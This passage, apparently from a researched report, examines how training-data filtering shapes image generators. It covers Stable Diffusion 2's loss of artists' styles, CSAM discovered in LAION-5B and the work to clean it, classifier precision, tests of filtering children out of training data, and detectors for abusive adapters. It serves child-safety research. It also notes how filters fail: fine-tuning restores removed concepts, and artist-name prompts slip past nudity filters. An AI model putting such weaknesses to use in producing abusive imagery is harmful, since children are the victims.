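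A model with a new text encoder can lose the ability to imitate an artist whose pictures are still in its training set. An encoder turns any name, such as "Greg Rutkowski", into numbers. If it was trained on many pictures with his name in the caption, those numbers will resemble the ones for "epic fantasy painting". The denoising network has been trained on many fantasy paintings by other people, so it can come close to his style without needing many of his own. If the name was rare in the encoder's training data, the encoder produces numbers much like those for any unfamiliar surname. The network can still learn what they stand for, but only from captions in its own training set that name him, and there were apparently too few of those.

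The new encoder probably doesn't explain everything users lost in 2.0. Version 2.1 kept that encoder, yet Stability AI announced that it brought back many of the old prompts and was much better at art styles. The changes the company listed were more data, more training and the looser filter. Some of the loss must therefore have been due to the training data or the length of training. A nudity filter strict enough to remove ordinary portraits may well have removed paintings too, even if Stability AI wasn't targeting any artist.

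The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* gives a different account, in which Stability AI deleted famous modern artists' names from the captions but kept their pictures. That contradicts Mostaque, and the company's announcements describe no such step. In both accounts the pictures stayed, so the model still learned from the artists' work even though it lost their names.

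For some names, then, Stable Diffusion 2.0 came close to the exclusion that the Open Model Initiative later wrote down for artists, and it got there largely by accident. It gave artists only part of what they had asked for. Typing Rutkowski's name no longer produced a flood of imitations, but the company did not claim to have taken his paintings out of the training data, as he had asked. (A few developers have since trained models without paintings, which is a much more drastic step.)

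The Algorithmic Bridge took the users' anger as evidence in the artists' favour. If the model was worthless without "in the style of", perhaps most of its value had come from the artists' work. This argument has some merit, though many people who typed Rutkowski's name were not especially interested in Rutkowski. Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, describes the name as a trick for getting high-quality fantasy art, and reports that listing what the picture should not contain worked very well in the new version, so users who only want better pictures can manage without the name.

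### What came back

Harrison Dupré reported that in 2023, after Rutkowski had made it clear that he did not want his art in AI systems, one person made an adapter for his style. That person needed neither Stability AI's help nor Rutkowski's consent. Adding a particular subject was also easy, since Microsoft's cloud service offered DreamBooth fine-tuning of version 2.1 with five to ten pictures.

Stable Diffusion never entirely lost the ability to produce sexual images. Wu and colleagues collected 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures, mostly written by users and mostly sexual, and generated ten pictures from each prompt with each version they tested. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker flagged 20.9% of the pictures from version 1.5, 14.4% from 2.1 and 11.3% from XL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. Because the prompts were chosen as likely to produce unsafe pictures,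 these rates don't describe ordinary use. The researchers did not test 2.0, whose stricter filter presumably left less sexual content behind.

Version 2.1 avoided nudity better when prompts used openly sexual words than when they used artists' names. Prompts naming William-Adolphe Bouguereau, a nineteenth-century painter known for female figures, still produced nude women. A prompt naming Milo Manara, who draws erotic comics, did too, even though it specified clothes. Both names evidently still had an effect after the change of encoder. A developer who tests a filter only with explicit words would miss such cases.

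Fine-tuning could have restored the rest, but few people seem to have bothered. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, counted the sexual models and adapters on Civitai built on each generation of Stable Diffusion:

| Base model | Tagged NSFW | NSFW for every 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 19,015 | 69 |

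Kamachee and colleagues read this as strong evidence that filtering reduces sexual use, though they allow that changes in design or in users' tastes may have contributed. The last column suggests that those other factors matter a lot. The ratios imply that version 1 had about 76,000 models without the tag and version 2 had roughly 900. The number of sexual models fell by a factor of about 200 and the number of other models by a factor of about 80, so most of the drop came from people not building on version 2 for any purpose.

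The filter may also have driven users away from 2.0. Kamachee and colleagues quote users who said the community abandoned it because it couldn't produce sexual images, while others complained about the loss of artists' names and the poor pictures of people. If so, the exclusion worked partly by making the model unpopular, which doesn't help a developer who wants people to adopt it.

Stability AI did not disclose whether it filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion XL. Kamachee and colleagues think the company had gone back to training on such images, because so many sexual adapters appeared. Wu and colleagues guess that it had filtered the data, because the model itself produced so few unsafe pictures. XL had the lowest score in Wu's tests but about a hundred times as many sexual derivatives as version 2, which suggests that a model's responses to prompts at release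 are a poor guide to what people will build on it.

People who wanted nudity or Rutkowski's style could also keep using version 1.5, which was easier than repairing version 2. As long as an older model without the exclusions is nearly as good, hardly anyone has to teach the newer one what was left out, so the small number of sexual adapters for version 2 is weak evidence of how hard that was.

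## LAION-5B: finding and removing child sexual abuse material

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that LAION-5B, the dataset behind Stability AI's models, contained links to CSAM. It was published in December 2023, a year after the company released Stable Diffusion 2.0. According to 404 Media, Thiel's team found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Roughly one in 5.8 million of the dataset's about 5.8 billion entries therefore linked to a confirmed abuse image.

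Hardly anyone would defend keeping child sexual abuse material in a training set, whatever they think about nudity or artists' names. Removing it is difficult in practice because a developer has to find a few thousand images among billions, usually without being allowed to look at them.

### A search without looking

LAION-5B is a list of links to pictures on the public web, not the pictures themselves. LAION (2023) explained that it took the links from Common Crawl, a free web index. LAION had tried to filter out illegal content before it published the list, but a reply on its chat server, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, warned users that some might remain.

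Thiel began the study in September 2023, after another researcher noticed suspicious keywords in a public dataset's captions, Fortune (2023) reports. Most American institutions may not view CSAM even to verify it. His team therefore used software to find the images and left the checking to child-protection organisations:

1. The team picked out the links that LAION's punsafe scores marked as unsafe.
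2. It submitted those links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares pictures with the fingerprints of known abuse images.
3. It widened the search by comparing exact file fingerprints, looking for pictures that closely resembled others, and running classifiers.
4. It reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which confirmed them where possible.

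PhotoDNA found 27 matches in the first segment of LAION-5B's multilingual part, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

The 1,008 confirmed images are a minimum. Some links had probably stopped working before the team could check them, and images that LAION had scored as harmless were much less likely to be checked. Thiel scanned only LAION's dataset, so other public collections may also contain such images.

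Other models besides Stable Diffusion drew on LAION's data, including Midjourney, a hosted image service, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The number of abuse images in a dataset doesn't show how much a particular model learned from them, and each developer filtered the data differently. Almost all the abuse images that LAION later identified scored high enough for explicit content that the strict cut-off for Stable Diffusion 2.0 would have removed them. Version 1.5 had no comparably strict filter.

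Thiel recommended ways to clean existing copies of the dataset, build better datasets, alter trained models and host them more carefully. This is advice for making open models safer, not an argument against publishing them. LAION went further and argued that openness is itself a safeguard, because anyone can inspect an open dataset. Thiel could not have searched the private collection behind DALL·E 2 in this way, which supports this argument. But nobody can recall a public dataset the way a company can delete a private one.

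### Fingerprints of known images

A fingerprint of this kind is called a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel changes the whole code, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes a picture or saves it in another format. A simple one works like this:

1. Turn the picture grey and shrink it to a grid of nine columns and eight rows.
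2. Compare each cell with the one to its right, and write 1 if it is brighter and 0 if it is not. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 digits.
3. Count the positions in which the digits of two pictures differ.

The fingerprints of two unrelated pictures will differ in about 32 of the 64 positions. If they differ in only three, one picture is almost certainly a copy of the other. PhotoDNA's fingerprints are more elaborate, but the idea is the same.

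Hashes let child-protection organisations help companies detect known abuse images without sharing the images themselves. Once an analyst has identified an abuse image, any company with the list of hashes can recognise copies of it. The method can't recognise an image that no analyst has seen, such as a new photograph or a picture that an image model has just produced.

### What a classifier adds

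A classifier estimates how likely a picture is to show abuse, even if nobody has reported the picture before. It learns from labelled examples, which very few organisations may lawfully hold. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new CSAM classifier that it had trained with NCMEC's help. A model card describes how a model works and where it fails. ROOST, which makes free online-safety software and worked with OpenAI on the launch, calls this the first model card for any CSAM classifier (*More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026).

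Two measures describe how well a classifier does:

recall = abuse images flagged / all abuse images

precision = abuse images flagged / all images flagged

Suppose a dataset of one billion pictures contains 1,000 abuse images, and a classifier has a recall of 90%. It flags 900 of them and misses 100. Its precision depends on how often it also flags an innocent picture:

| Innocent pictures flagged | False alarms | Abuse images flagged | Precision |
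|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 900 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 900 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 47% |

The classifier in the top row correctly clears 99.9% of innocent pictures, but only about one in 1,100 of its flags is correct, because innocent pictures far outnumber abuse images. On a test set with 1,000 of each, the same classifier would flag 900 abuse images and one innocent picture, for a precision of 99.9%. ROOST notes that OpenAI's model card includes a warning to users about this gap between test results and real use.

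OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on pictures that its users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abuse images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct. At fal, an early tester of the new classifier, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. The share of correct flags would probably be much lower on pictures gathered from the web, where abuse images are rarer than on a service that some people try to misuse.

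Low precision is less of a problem when cleaning a training set than when moderating a website. A developer who discarded every flagged picture in the top row would remove 0.1% of the dataset and would not have to accuse anyone. But pictures discarded without review would not be reported, and finding the 900 worth reporting would require reviewing a million. A developer could reasonably remove all the flagged pictures from the dataset and have trained reviewers examine only those with the highest scores.

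Recall is the more serious problem, because the images a classifier misses stay in the training data. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal flagged only 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If a developer used it as a filter and got the same results, abuse images tagged as showing Black people would be two and a half to four times as likely to remain as those in the other groups. The classifier is also weaker on the youngest children, and OpenAI had not yet tested it on video. Other makers of such tools publish no comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether their classifiers do better.

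### 2,236 links

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and a smaller dataset on 19 December 2023. It later complained that it had first heard of the findings from the press, a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. An earlier warning would have let LAION take the links down sooner, but it would not have reached people who had already downloaded the pictures.

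On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the dataset. It had obtained 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes CSAM online, as well as a separate list from Thiel. LAION had already calculated hashes for its images in early 2023 for a different security project, so it could compare them with the lists without opening any suspicious links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel's study had confirmed.

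The original dataset may well have contained more abuse images than LAION found. LAION describes its count of 2,236 links as an upper bound and says it refutes claims that there were many thousands, but the bound applies only to images that its partners knew about by July 2024. LAION also compared exact hashes, not perceptual ones, so it could have missed a resized copy of a known image. LAION is right that the number of working links was probably lower than 2,236, since child-protection organisations try to get known images taken down.

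Deleting only the 2,236 links would have let anyone with an old copy compare it with the new one and get a list of suspected CSAM. So LAION also removed many other entries, about 65 million in one edition and 176 million in a stricter one that leaves out most sexual content. In the less strict edition, suspected links make up only about one in 29,000 of the deletions. Organisations that still have the old dataset can therefore use the comparison to clean it without learning which links were suspected CSAM.

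(LAION removed 399 more links after Human Rights Watch reported that they led to private information about children. Those pictures were legal, and LAION could confirm the problem for only some of them, but it removed all the links as a precaution.)

LAION urged everyone to switch to the new version but can't make them do so. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that open datasets of this kind are hard to clean because no central authority hosts the pictures. Each person who used the list of links downloaded their own copies from thousands of websites, and may still have pictures that those websites have since deleted.

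Models trained on the old data are even harder to correct, because removing a link from LAION's list does not change their weights. Their developers would have to retrain them from scratch or try concept erasure.

Thiel also suggested to Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering older versions of such models for download, particularly those that people often used to make abusive images. He criticised Civitai for lacking safeguards. According to Global Village Space, the start-up Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face at about the time of Re-LAION's release. The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

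### What the developers promised

The child-safety pledge of Thorn and All Tech Is Human, which Civitai and later Invoke joined, is called Safety by Design. Nine other companies signed it in April 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Thorn (2024) lists what they promised to do about training data:

- avoid sources with a known risk of containing CSAM, or reduce that risk
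- find and remove CSAM from their datasets, and report confirmed cases to the authorities
- address the risk that comes from having pictures of children and adult sexual content in the same dataset

The commitments also cover sexualised images of children that fall short of the legal definition of CSAM.

A year later, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) reported what the companies said they had done. The clearest result came from Google, which found several instances of CSAM while preparing datasets in 2025, before any training, and reported them to NCMEC. This suggests that the problem was not limited to LAION and that checking before training works, at least for images the tools can recognise. Meta said it filtered all its datasets except those that people had fully reviewed or that came from platforms with standard protections, so it relied on checks by others for some of its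 data.

Mistral AI, which did not make image generators, reported that it had audited all of its datasets and removed all nudity without examining it further. This approach spares its staff from seeing abuse images. But Portnoff and Simpson caution that a general nudity filter can miss signs specific to CSAM, and that sexualised images of children may contain no nudity. Anthropic, whose models also did not produce images, was still setting up its hash matching. OpenAI said only that it took steps to remove harmful content. Stability AI, whose models had prompted much of the concern, referred readers to its own transparency report instead of answering the survey.

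Metaphysic reported that its staff had looked at every item in its training data and found no CSAM. It could do this because film studios supplied the material for particular projects. One person looking at each image in LAION-5B for one second would need about 184 years without a break. Metaphysic was the only company in the survey to describe separating sexual content from pictures of children, although Mistral AI's removal of all nudity has much the same purpose.

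Thorn did not verify these accounts either, and they cover only companies that chose to take part. Black Forest Labs, which supplied Mistral AI with its image generator, did not take part.

### The lawful pictures that remain

A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content could combine the two to produce CSAM, even if its developer had removed every abuse image, including those not on any list. In *Safety by Design* (2025), Thorn concluded from the companies' first year that removing CSAM from training data isn't enough for this reason, and that more of the companies needed to address the problem.

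Even the stricter edition of Re-LAION-5B would teach a model something about both sexual content and children. It keeps ordinary pictures of children, as well as pictures that LAION's classifier rates as up to 45% likely to be explicit, compared with a limit of 10% for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Someone fine-tuning a model for abuse would therefore start with most of the necessary capabilities already in place, so removing the abuse images does little to make relearning harder.

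There are good reasons to remove the abuse images anyway. Possessing them is a crime in most places, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that each viewing harms the children in them again. A model may also learn details from real abuse images that it would not get from combining other pictures. Thiel's report also raised the question of whether developers should train on any photographs of children, even lawful and harmless ones. Leaving those out would mean finding many millions of ordinary pictures, such as school portraits and family holiday photos, and no organisation keeps a list of hashes for them.

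## Filtering children out of the training data: a controlled test

Creţu and colleagues tried to remove every picture of a child from two public datasets, trained image models on what was left, and measured how hard it was to make the models generate a picture of a child. The Open Model Initiative had planned the same kind of filter, and the companies behind the Safety by Design pledge had promised to deal with training data that mixes children and adult sexual content. Before this study, which Creţu presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, nobody had tested whether removing pictures of children would work.

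### Choosing what to remove

Creţu and colleagues define concept filtering with a formula:

filtered dataset = D without D(C′)

D is the full set of captioned pictures, C′ is the list of concepts to remove, and D(C′) is the set of pictures in D that show at least one of those concepts. The filter succeeds if it is very difficult to produce some unwanted concept with a model trained on the remaining pictures.

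To prevent a model from generating CSAM, a developer can choose among several kinds of images to filter out of the training data. Removing all people, as OpenAI did for the small GLIDE model, prevents CSAM but leaves a model with far fewer uses. Stability AI tried to remove sexual content instead. Creţu and colleagues removed children, because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Their definition covers paintings and other fictional depictions as well as photographs, and includes pictures that show only part of a child's body, since a model can learn what a child looks like from any of these.

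### Counting attempts

An image model draws a different picture each time, so it is hard to say that a model simply can or can't draw something. Creţu and colleagues count attempts instead. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, all of n attempts fail with probability (1 − r)^n. Their measure of difficulty is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ 0.95

The difficulty is the smallest number of attempts that gives someone at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. If r, the chance of success on each attempt, is 0.3, eight attempts give 1 − 0.7^8 = 0.942 and nine give 0.960, so the difficulty is 9.

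To raise the difficulty to 1,000 attempts, a filter would have to bring r down to about 0.3%, but at five seconds per picture, 1,000 attempts take less than an hour and a half. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer choose a length of time that would count as safe, such as 20 years, and require that adapting the model and making the attempts together take at least that long. At the same speed, 20 years is enough for about 126 million attempts, so r would have to be around one in 42 million, which is too low for any developer to confirm by looking at samples.

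### Finding the children

The researchers tested more than 20 ways of detecting children on two sets of hand-labelled pictures. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Creţu and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger set, which contains 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images. Of these pictures, 1,675 show a child. The table gives the best results from captions alone and from pictures alone, and two results from using both.

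| What the method used | Children found | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, read by a language model | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Pictures, examined by a model that answers questions about images | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Pictures and captions, with a language model | 91.7% | 17.5% |
| Pictures and captions, with a long list of keywords | 93.9% | 35.0% |

The last step, from 91.7% to 93.9%, doubled the false alarms, partly because the keyword search also matched parts of longer words. For instance, it flagged any caption with the word "celebration" because it contains "brat".

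If a developer applied the best method to two billion pictures, and 7% of them showed children, as in CC3M, there would be 140 million pictures of children. The filter would miss 6.1% of these, leaving about 8.5 million in the training data. It also discarded 27.2% of CC3M as a whole. At that rate it would discard 544 million of the two billion pictures, of which only about 131 million, roughly a quarter, would show a child.

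Running the filter on that many pictures would take one processor more than ten years. A large company could spread the work over 1,000 processors and finish in about four days, but a volunteer project probably could not. The combination that was most accurate on the hand-labelled set relied on commercial services, and Creţu and colleagues estimated that running it on the whole dataset would take 11,920 days and cost $23,400. To save time and money, they used the keyword combination on the whole dataset as well, although it found only 87.3% of the children in the hand-labelled set.

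### Children wearing glasses

The researchers could not lawfully or ethically check whether their models produced CSAM, so they tested for images of children wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for sexual content. They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses change a person's appearance and can affect whether a viewer recognises the person as a child.

Children wearing glasses are a much simpler stand-in for CSAM, since glasses are a small object in a predictable place and the test covers only pictures that show a face. The comparison also has a flaw that is hard to avoid, because the unfiltered datasets presumably contained some children in glasses, and models trained on them could learn the combination directly. A real developer would have removed any CSAM it could find, so its model would have to combine the two concepts itself.

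Creţu and colleagues trained models on the 2.3 million pictures they could download from CC3M and on 34.3 million from LAION-Face, a collection of web pictures in which software had detected a human face. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on the filtered version. Both models had the same starting weights and saw the pictures in the same order, so that any difference would come from the filter. They trained only the denoising network and used the ready-made CLIP text encoder, whose own training data had not been filtered for children, so the filtered models still received a usable numerical representation of words such as "child".

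The researchers estimate that the filters left at least 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M (roughly 0.6% of the filtered dataset) and about 519,000 in LAION-Face (roughly 2%).

The researchers recruited 1,135 people online to rate how confident they were that a picture showed a child wearing glasses. An attempt counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident. The filtered CC3M model needed 12 attempts to reach the 95% mark, and the filtered LAION-Face model needed 9. Automatically searching for better prompts reduced these numbers to 9 and 7.

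*Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, an article by Koltermann (2026) from Creţu's research centre, reports that filtering increased the number of attempts needed by up to 10. The unfiltered CC3M model must therefore have needed about two. The formula then implies that the filter cut the success rate of a single attempt from at least 78% to about 23%. Despite this large drop, the filter does little to stop a person who is willing to try a dozen times.

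Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be even less effective for models trained on billions of pictures, because the filter would miss more children and the models would be better at combining concepts. The lower count for LAION-Face fits this prediction, but the filter also missed about twice as large a share of the children in that dataset, so dataset size is not the only possible explanation.

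The filter had a clearer effect on age. Raters also estimated the age of the youngest person in each picture that they judged a success:

| Model | Average age, CC3M | Average age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, with automated prompt search | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned | 11.3 | 9.9 |

A sexual picture of a 15-year-old is still CSAM. But people often disagree about whether someone in a picture is 16 or 19, so some of the filtered models' successes may have been pictures of young adults whom the raters took for teenagers, which no filter on children could prevent. The published counts treat a picture of anyone under 18 as a success, so the 12 attempts are weak evidence of how hard it was to get a picture of a young child from a filtered model, which was presumably a good deal harder than getting one of a teenager.

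### Putting the children back

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on a small sample of ordinary pictures of children, not selected for glasses. Afterwards, the CC3M model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no more attempts than its counterpart. Allowing for differences in style and quality, raters judged the children in the filtered models' images to be 2.6 and 3.3 years older than those in the unfiltered models' images. Before fine-tuning, the gap was more than seven years.

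Training the CC3M model from scratch took five days on four data-centre processors. Fine-tuning it took less than half an hour on one, which is less than a thousandth of the processor time. Creţu and colleagues' standard for open weights is that adapting a model should take about as much work as training a new one, and the filter fell far short of it. The fine-tuning pictures were also lawful and easy to find, which supports the worry that an illustrator could undo the Open Model Initiative's exclusion without meaning any harm.

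Filtering made no measurable difference to personalisation. The researchers used DreamBooth to teach the models the faces of three child actors who had become famous after the datasets were collected, and whom none of the models could draw by name. Raters were about equally confident, for filtered and unfiltered models, that the pictures showed the right child and that the child was wearing glasses. The test was small, with ten pictures per child from each model and five raters from the research team, so it could have missed a modest difference, but it would have detected one large enough to offer real protection.

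(The researchers kept these ratings within the team because they thought it unethical to show strangers pictures of identifiable children without consent. They had taken the photographs from the actors' public social media profiles, and later wrote that ideally they would have asked the children and their parents.)

### A perfect filter, simulated with a Pokémon

These filters may have missed some images of children, and a model trained on none at all might be much harder to adapt. Labelling a whole dataset by hand was too expensive, so Creţu and colleagues looked for a subject that could not have been in an existing model's training data. They chose Sprigatito, a green, cat-like Pokémon that first appeared in November 2022, three months after Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out.

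The model could not draw Sprigatito from its name or from any of 20 descriptions, each of which the researchers tried five times. They then fine-tuned it on 200 pictures of the creature and asked for Sprigatito wearing glasses. Of 100 results, 87 showed it.

The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "little cat", which might have helped the model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the letters of the name scrambled, they got 85 successes. The model had learned the creature from the pictures and could combine it with glasses, which it had already learned.

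This is good evidence that a model can still learn a concept after a perfect filter has removed it from the training data, but weaker evidence of how much work it would take to relearn children. Sprigatito is a single character with one fixed appearance, and the training data already included plenty of cats and cartoon animals. Children vary far more in age, appearance and pose. But training on adults already teaches a model most of what it needs to draw a child, probably more than training on cats teaches it about drawing a Pokémon. One author also judged all the pictures alone, though a green cat in glasses is easier to identify than a teenager's age.

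### Mothers, women and playgrounds

Filtering out pictures of children also removes everything else in those pictures. Creţu and colleagues first compared the models on a standard measure of overall image quality and found no significant change in six of eight comparisons. Because an average can hide damage to particular subjects, they also prompted each model 50 times for a "mother", a "woman" and a "playground", and had people rate the pictures.

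Mothers changed the most. Raters judged them 12.5 years older in pictures from the filtered CC3M model and 8.8 years older in pictures from the filtered LAION-Face model. Koltermann reports that mothers from the unfiltered models often held babies, which disappeared after filtering. The mothers probably look older because those photographed with small children tend to be young, so removing these photographs leaves the older mothers. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings, though they did not measure this.

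For "woman", the filter had no significant effect on age or on how confident raters were that the picture showed a woman. However, the odds of getting a painting or other stylised picture of a woman were about twice as high with the filtered LAION-Face model as with the unfiltered one.

Filtering out children made playgrounds much harder to generate with the LAION-Face model but not with the CC3M model. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures are mostly children's, so the filter probably removed most of the playgrounds. More than half the pictures in CC3M show no people, so enough empty playgrounds remained for the model to learn from.

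Filtering with detectors that raised fewer false alarms did not solve the problem. The new LAION-Face model no longer showed a significant change in the mothers' ages, while the new CC3M model produced significantly fewer playgrounds than the one trained without a filter, which had not happened with the first filter. The researchers trained only one model with each filter, so some of these changes may be chance differences between training runs. But at least part of the damage must come from removing images of children, rather than from false alarms. A larger dataset would probably keep enough playgrounds to teach the concept, but it would not correct the mothers' ages, because the remaining photographs would be skewed in the same way.

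### Does "no protection" hold up?

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of the training data offers limited protection when a model is available only through a service, and none when its weights are open. The models they tested were small and produced images of only 256 by 256 pixels. A wealthy developer could filter better than they did by combining more detectors and paying people to check the doubtful cases.

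Better filtering would help mainly against people who only type prompts. It would help much less against fine-tuning, for which the Pokémon test is more relevant evidence. A more serious objection is that the stand-in is simple. Sexual content is harder to combine with a child's appearance than a pair of glasses is, so a filtered model might need many more than 12 attempts to produce CSAM. But an unfiltered model would have some of the same difficulty, and the difference between the two measures the filter's effect.

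So "no protection" is close to right if someone is prepared to fine-tune the model. About three years of the age difference survived fine-tuning, which is too little for a developer to call the filter a safeguard. The experiment doesn't settle whether Stability AI or the Open Model Initiative made the better choice, because Creţu and colleagues never tried removing sexual content instead of images of children. The Pokémon result suggests that fine-tuning could restore either.

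The conclusion is less convincing for people who use an open model without training it further, some of whom get pictures they did not ask for. In *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models*, Göller and Steinebach (2026) of Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute, prompted six widely used generators for erotic pictures of adults and ran age-estimation software on the 400,000 results. All six generators produced people whom the software classified as minors. ATHENE (2026), the cybersecurity research centre to which the project belongs, reports that the share of such pictures reached 36%.

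The people in these pictures do not exist, so they have no true age, and software that mistakes some 20-year-olds for 17-year-olds will inflate the count. Even so, a rate close to this would be a problem for ordinary users because, as ATHENE points out, possessing such pictures can be a crime in Germany even when unintentional. A model trained on few or no images of children generates older-looking people, so filtering might reduce these accidents even though it does little against deliberate abuse. This may be the best remaining argument for the filter, but neither study tested it.

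### Testing without producing a picture

Göller and Steinebach's results also show why prompting a model only for images of adults is not a safe way to test it. The usual approach, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful images and examine the results, is worse because trying to generate CSAM is illegal in the United States whatever the purpose. A developer or website can therefore break the law by testing a model this way.

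Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, describe a way around this that does not involve a stand-in. The researchers, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, wanted to help sites that host adapters recognise those that someone has trained on CSAM. Their method, Gaussian probing, works as follows:

1. Load the adapter into its base model.
2. Give the model random noise and no prompt, and let it begin removing the noise as usual.
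3. At each step, record the numbers inside a few chosen layers of the denoising network.
4. Average these numbers over all the steps and over many samples of noise, up to 1,024 in the experiments.
5. Pass the averages to a classifier that has learned from adapters whose training material is known.

The program never passes the result to the autoencoder, so it never produces a picture. The method relies on an adapter changing the network's calculations even without a prompt. For a small adapter, the change in the recorded numbers is roughly proportional to the change in the weights, and the weights that matter most to the drawing process have more influence. Adapters trained on the same kind of picture should therefore change the recorded numbers in similar ways, whatever settings their makers used.

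Suriyakumar and colleagues first checked this on lawful material. They trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, and the classifier separated the two groups well. It might have done so by recognising particular datasets, so they also tested it on adapters trained on two different ordinary datasets. On two of the three base models it did little better than guessing at telling these apart, as it should if it responds to sexual content.

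The researchers then compared Gaussian probing with a simpler method that uses the adapter's weights directly. They measured both by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On adapters from Civitai, both methods scored 0.92. After the researchers rescaled the weights, as an uploader might do to disguise an adapter, the simpler method fell to 0.83, while Gaussian probing scored 0.94. The simpler method had apparently relied on a difference in training, since makers of sexual adapters tend to train them harder.

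For the final test, the researchers were given access to adapters specialised in CSAM by organisations that may lawfully hold such material, but did not receive the adapters or any images. Eighteen were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for Stable Diffusion XL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev, a newer open-weight model. Gaussian probing identified all 126. It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2% for FLUX.1-dev. It also flagged a few per cent of the adult sexual adapters, and the researchers suspect that some of the flagged ones had been trained on abuse material.

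WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, calls this 100% accuracy. The paper presents the result as evidence that the groups can be separated, not as a promise of near-perfect detection in practice. The formula for counting attempts supports that caution, because it shows that a detector that misses 15% of abusive adapters would still find all 18 about one time in twenty. As with image classifiers, false alarms could also outnumber correct flags on a large site where few adapters are abusive. Staff can't settle doubtful cases by generating pictures, so a site would need other evidence before reporting anyone.

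A quicker test followed the same month. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined adapters without running a model at all. An adapter adds a correction BA to a table of weights. In the simplest case, this correction has two parts, a cue a and a direction w, and its effect on an input x is

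BA·x = γ (a·x) w

The cue a determines when the adapter acts, w is what it adds to the network's calculations, and γ is its strength. Rescaling the adapter changes γ and choosing a different trigger word changes a, but w has to stay much the same for the adapter to draw the same subject. Standard linear algebra can recover w from the weights on an ordinary computer.

Africa and colleagues used only harmless material, with age as a stand-in. They trained 300 adapters on computer-generated faces of children, youths and adults, and their classifier distinguished the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. For adapters trained on mixtures of adults and children, the classifier's "child" score rose steadily with the share of children. The classifier also made no confident mistakes on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects such as birds and textures. On a broader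 test with seven kinds of subject, Gaussian probing did slightly better, and combining the two methods worked best.

Only Suriyakumar and colleagues have tested their method on real abusive adapters. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that recognising children does not guarantee recognising children combined with sexual content. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade their method and withheld the details.

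The two methods would serve different purposes for a base model trained without images of children. Gaussian probing is meant to detect adapters trained directly on abuse material. It would correctly pass an adapter trained on school photographs, but that adapter would restore the ability to depict children, which a model that can generate nudity could then combine with it. The age test could identify such an adapter, but nearly everyone who made one would have an innocent reason, so a site that blocked them all would mostly be blocking people such as illustrators and parents.

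Neither team tested base models. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their approach could work on these models, which are much larger and for which labelled examples are even scarcer. Until someone finds out, a developer who wants to know whether its filter worked has to test it with a stand-in such as glasses. Creţu told Koltermann that researchers need better stand-ins that imitate what an abuser is trying to do but are lawful and ethical to test.

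## Removing artists' names or removing the art: Pony Diffusion and Blank Canvas

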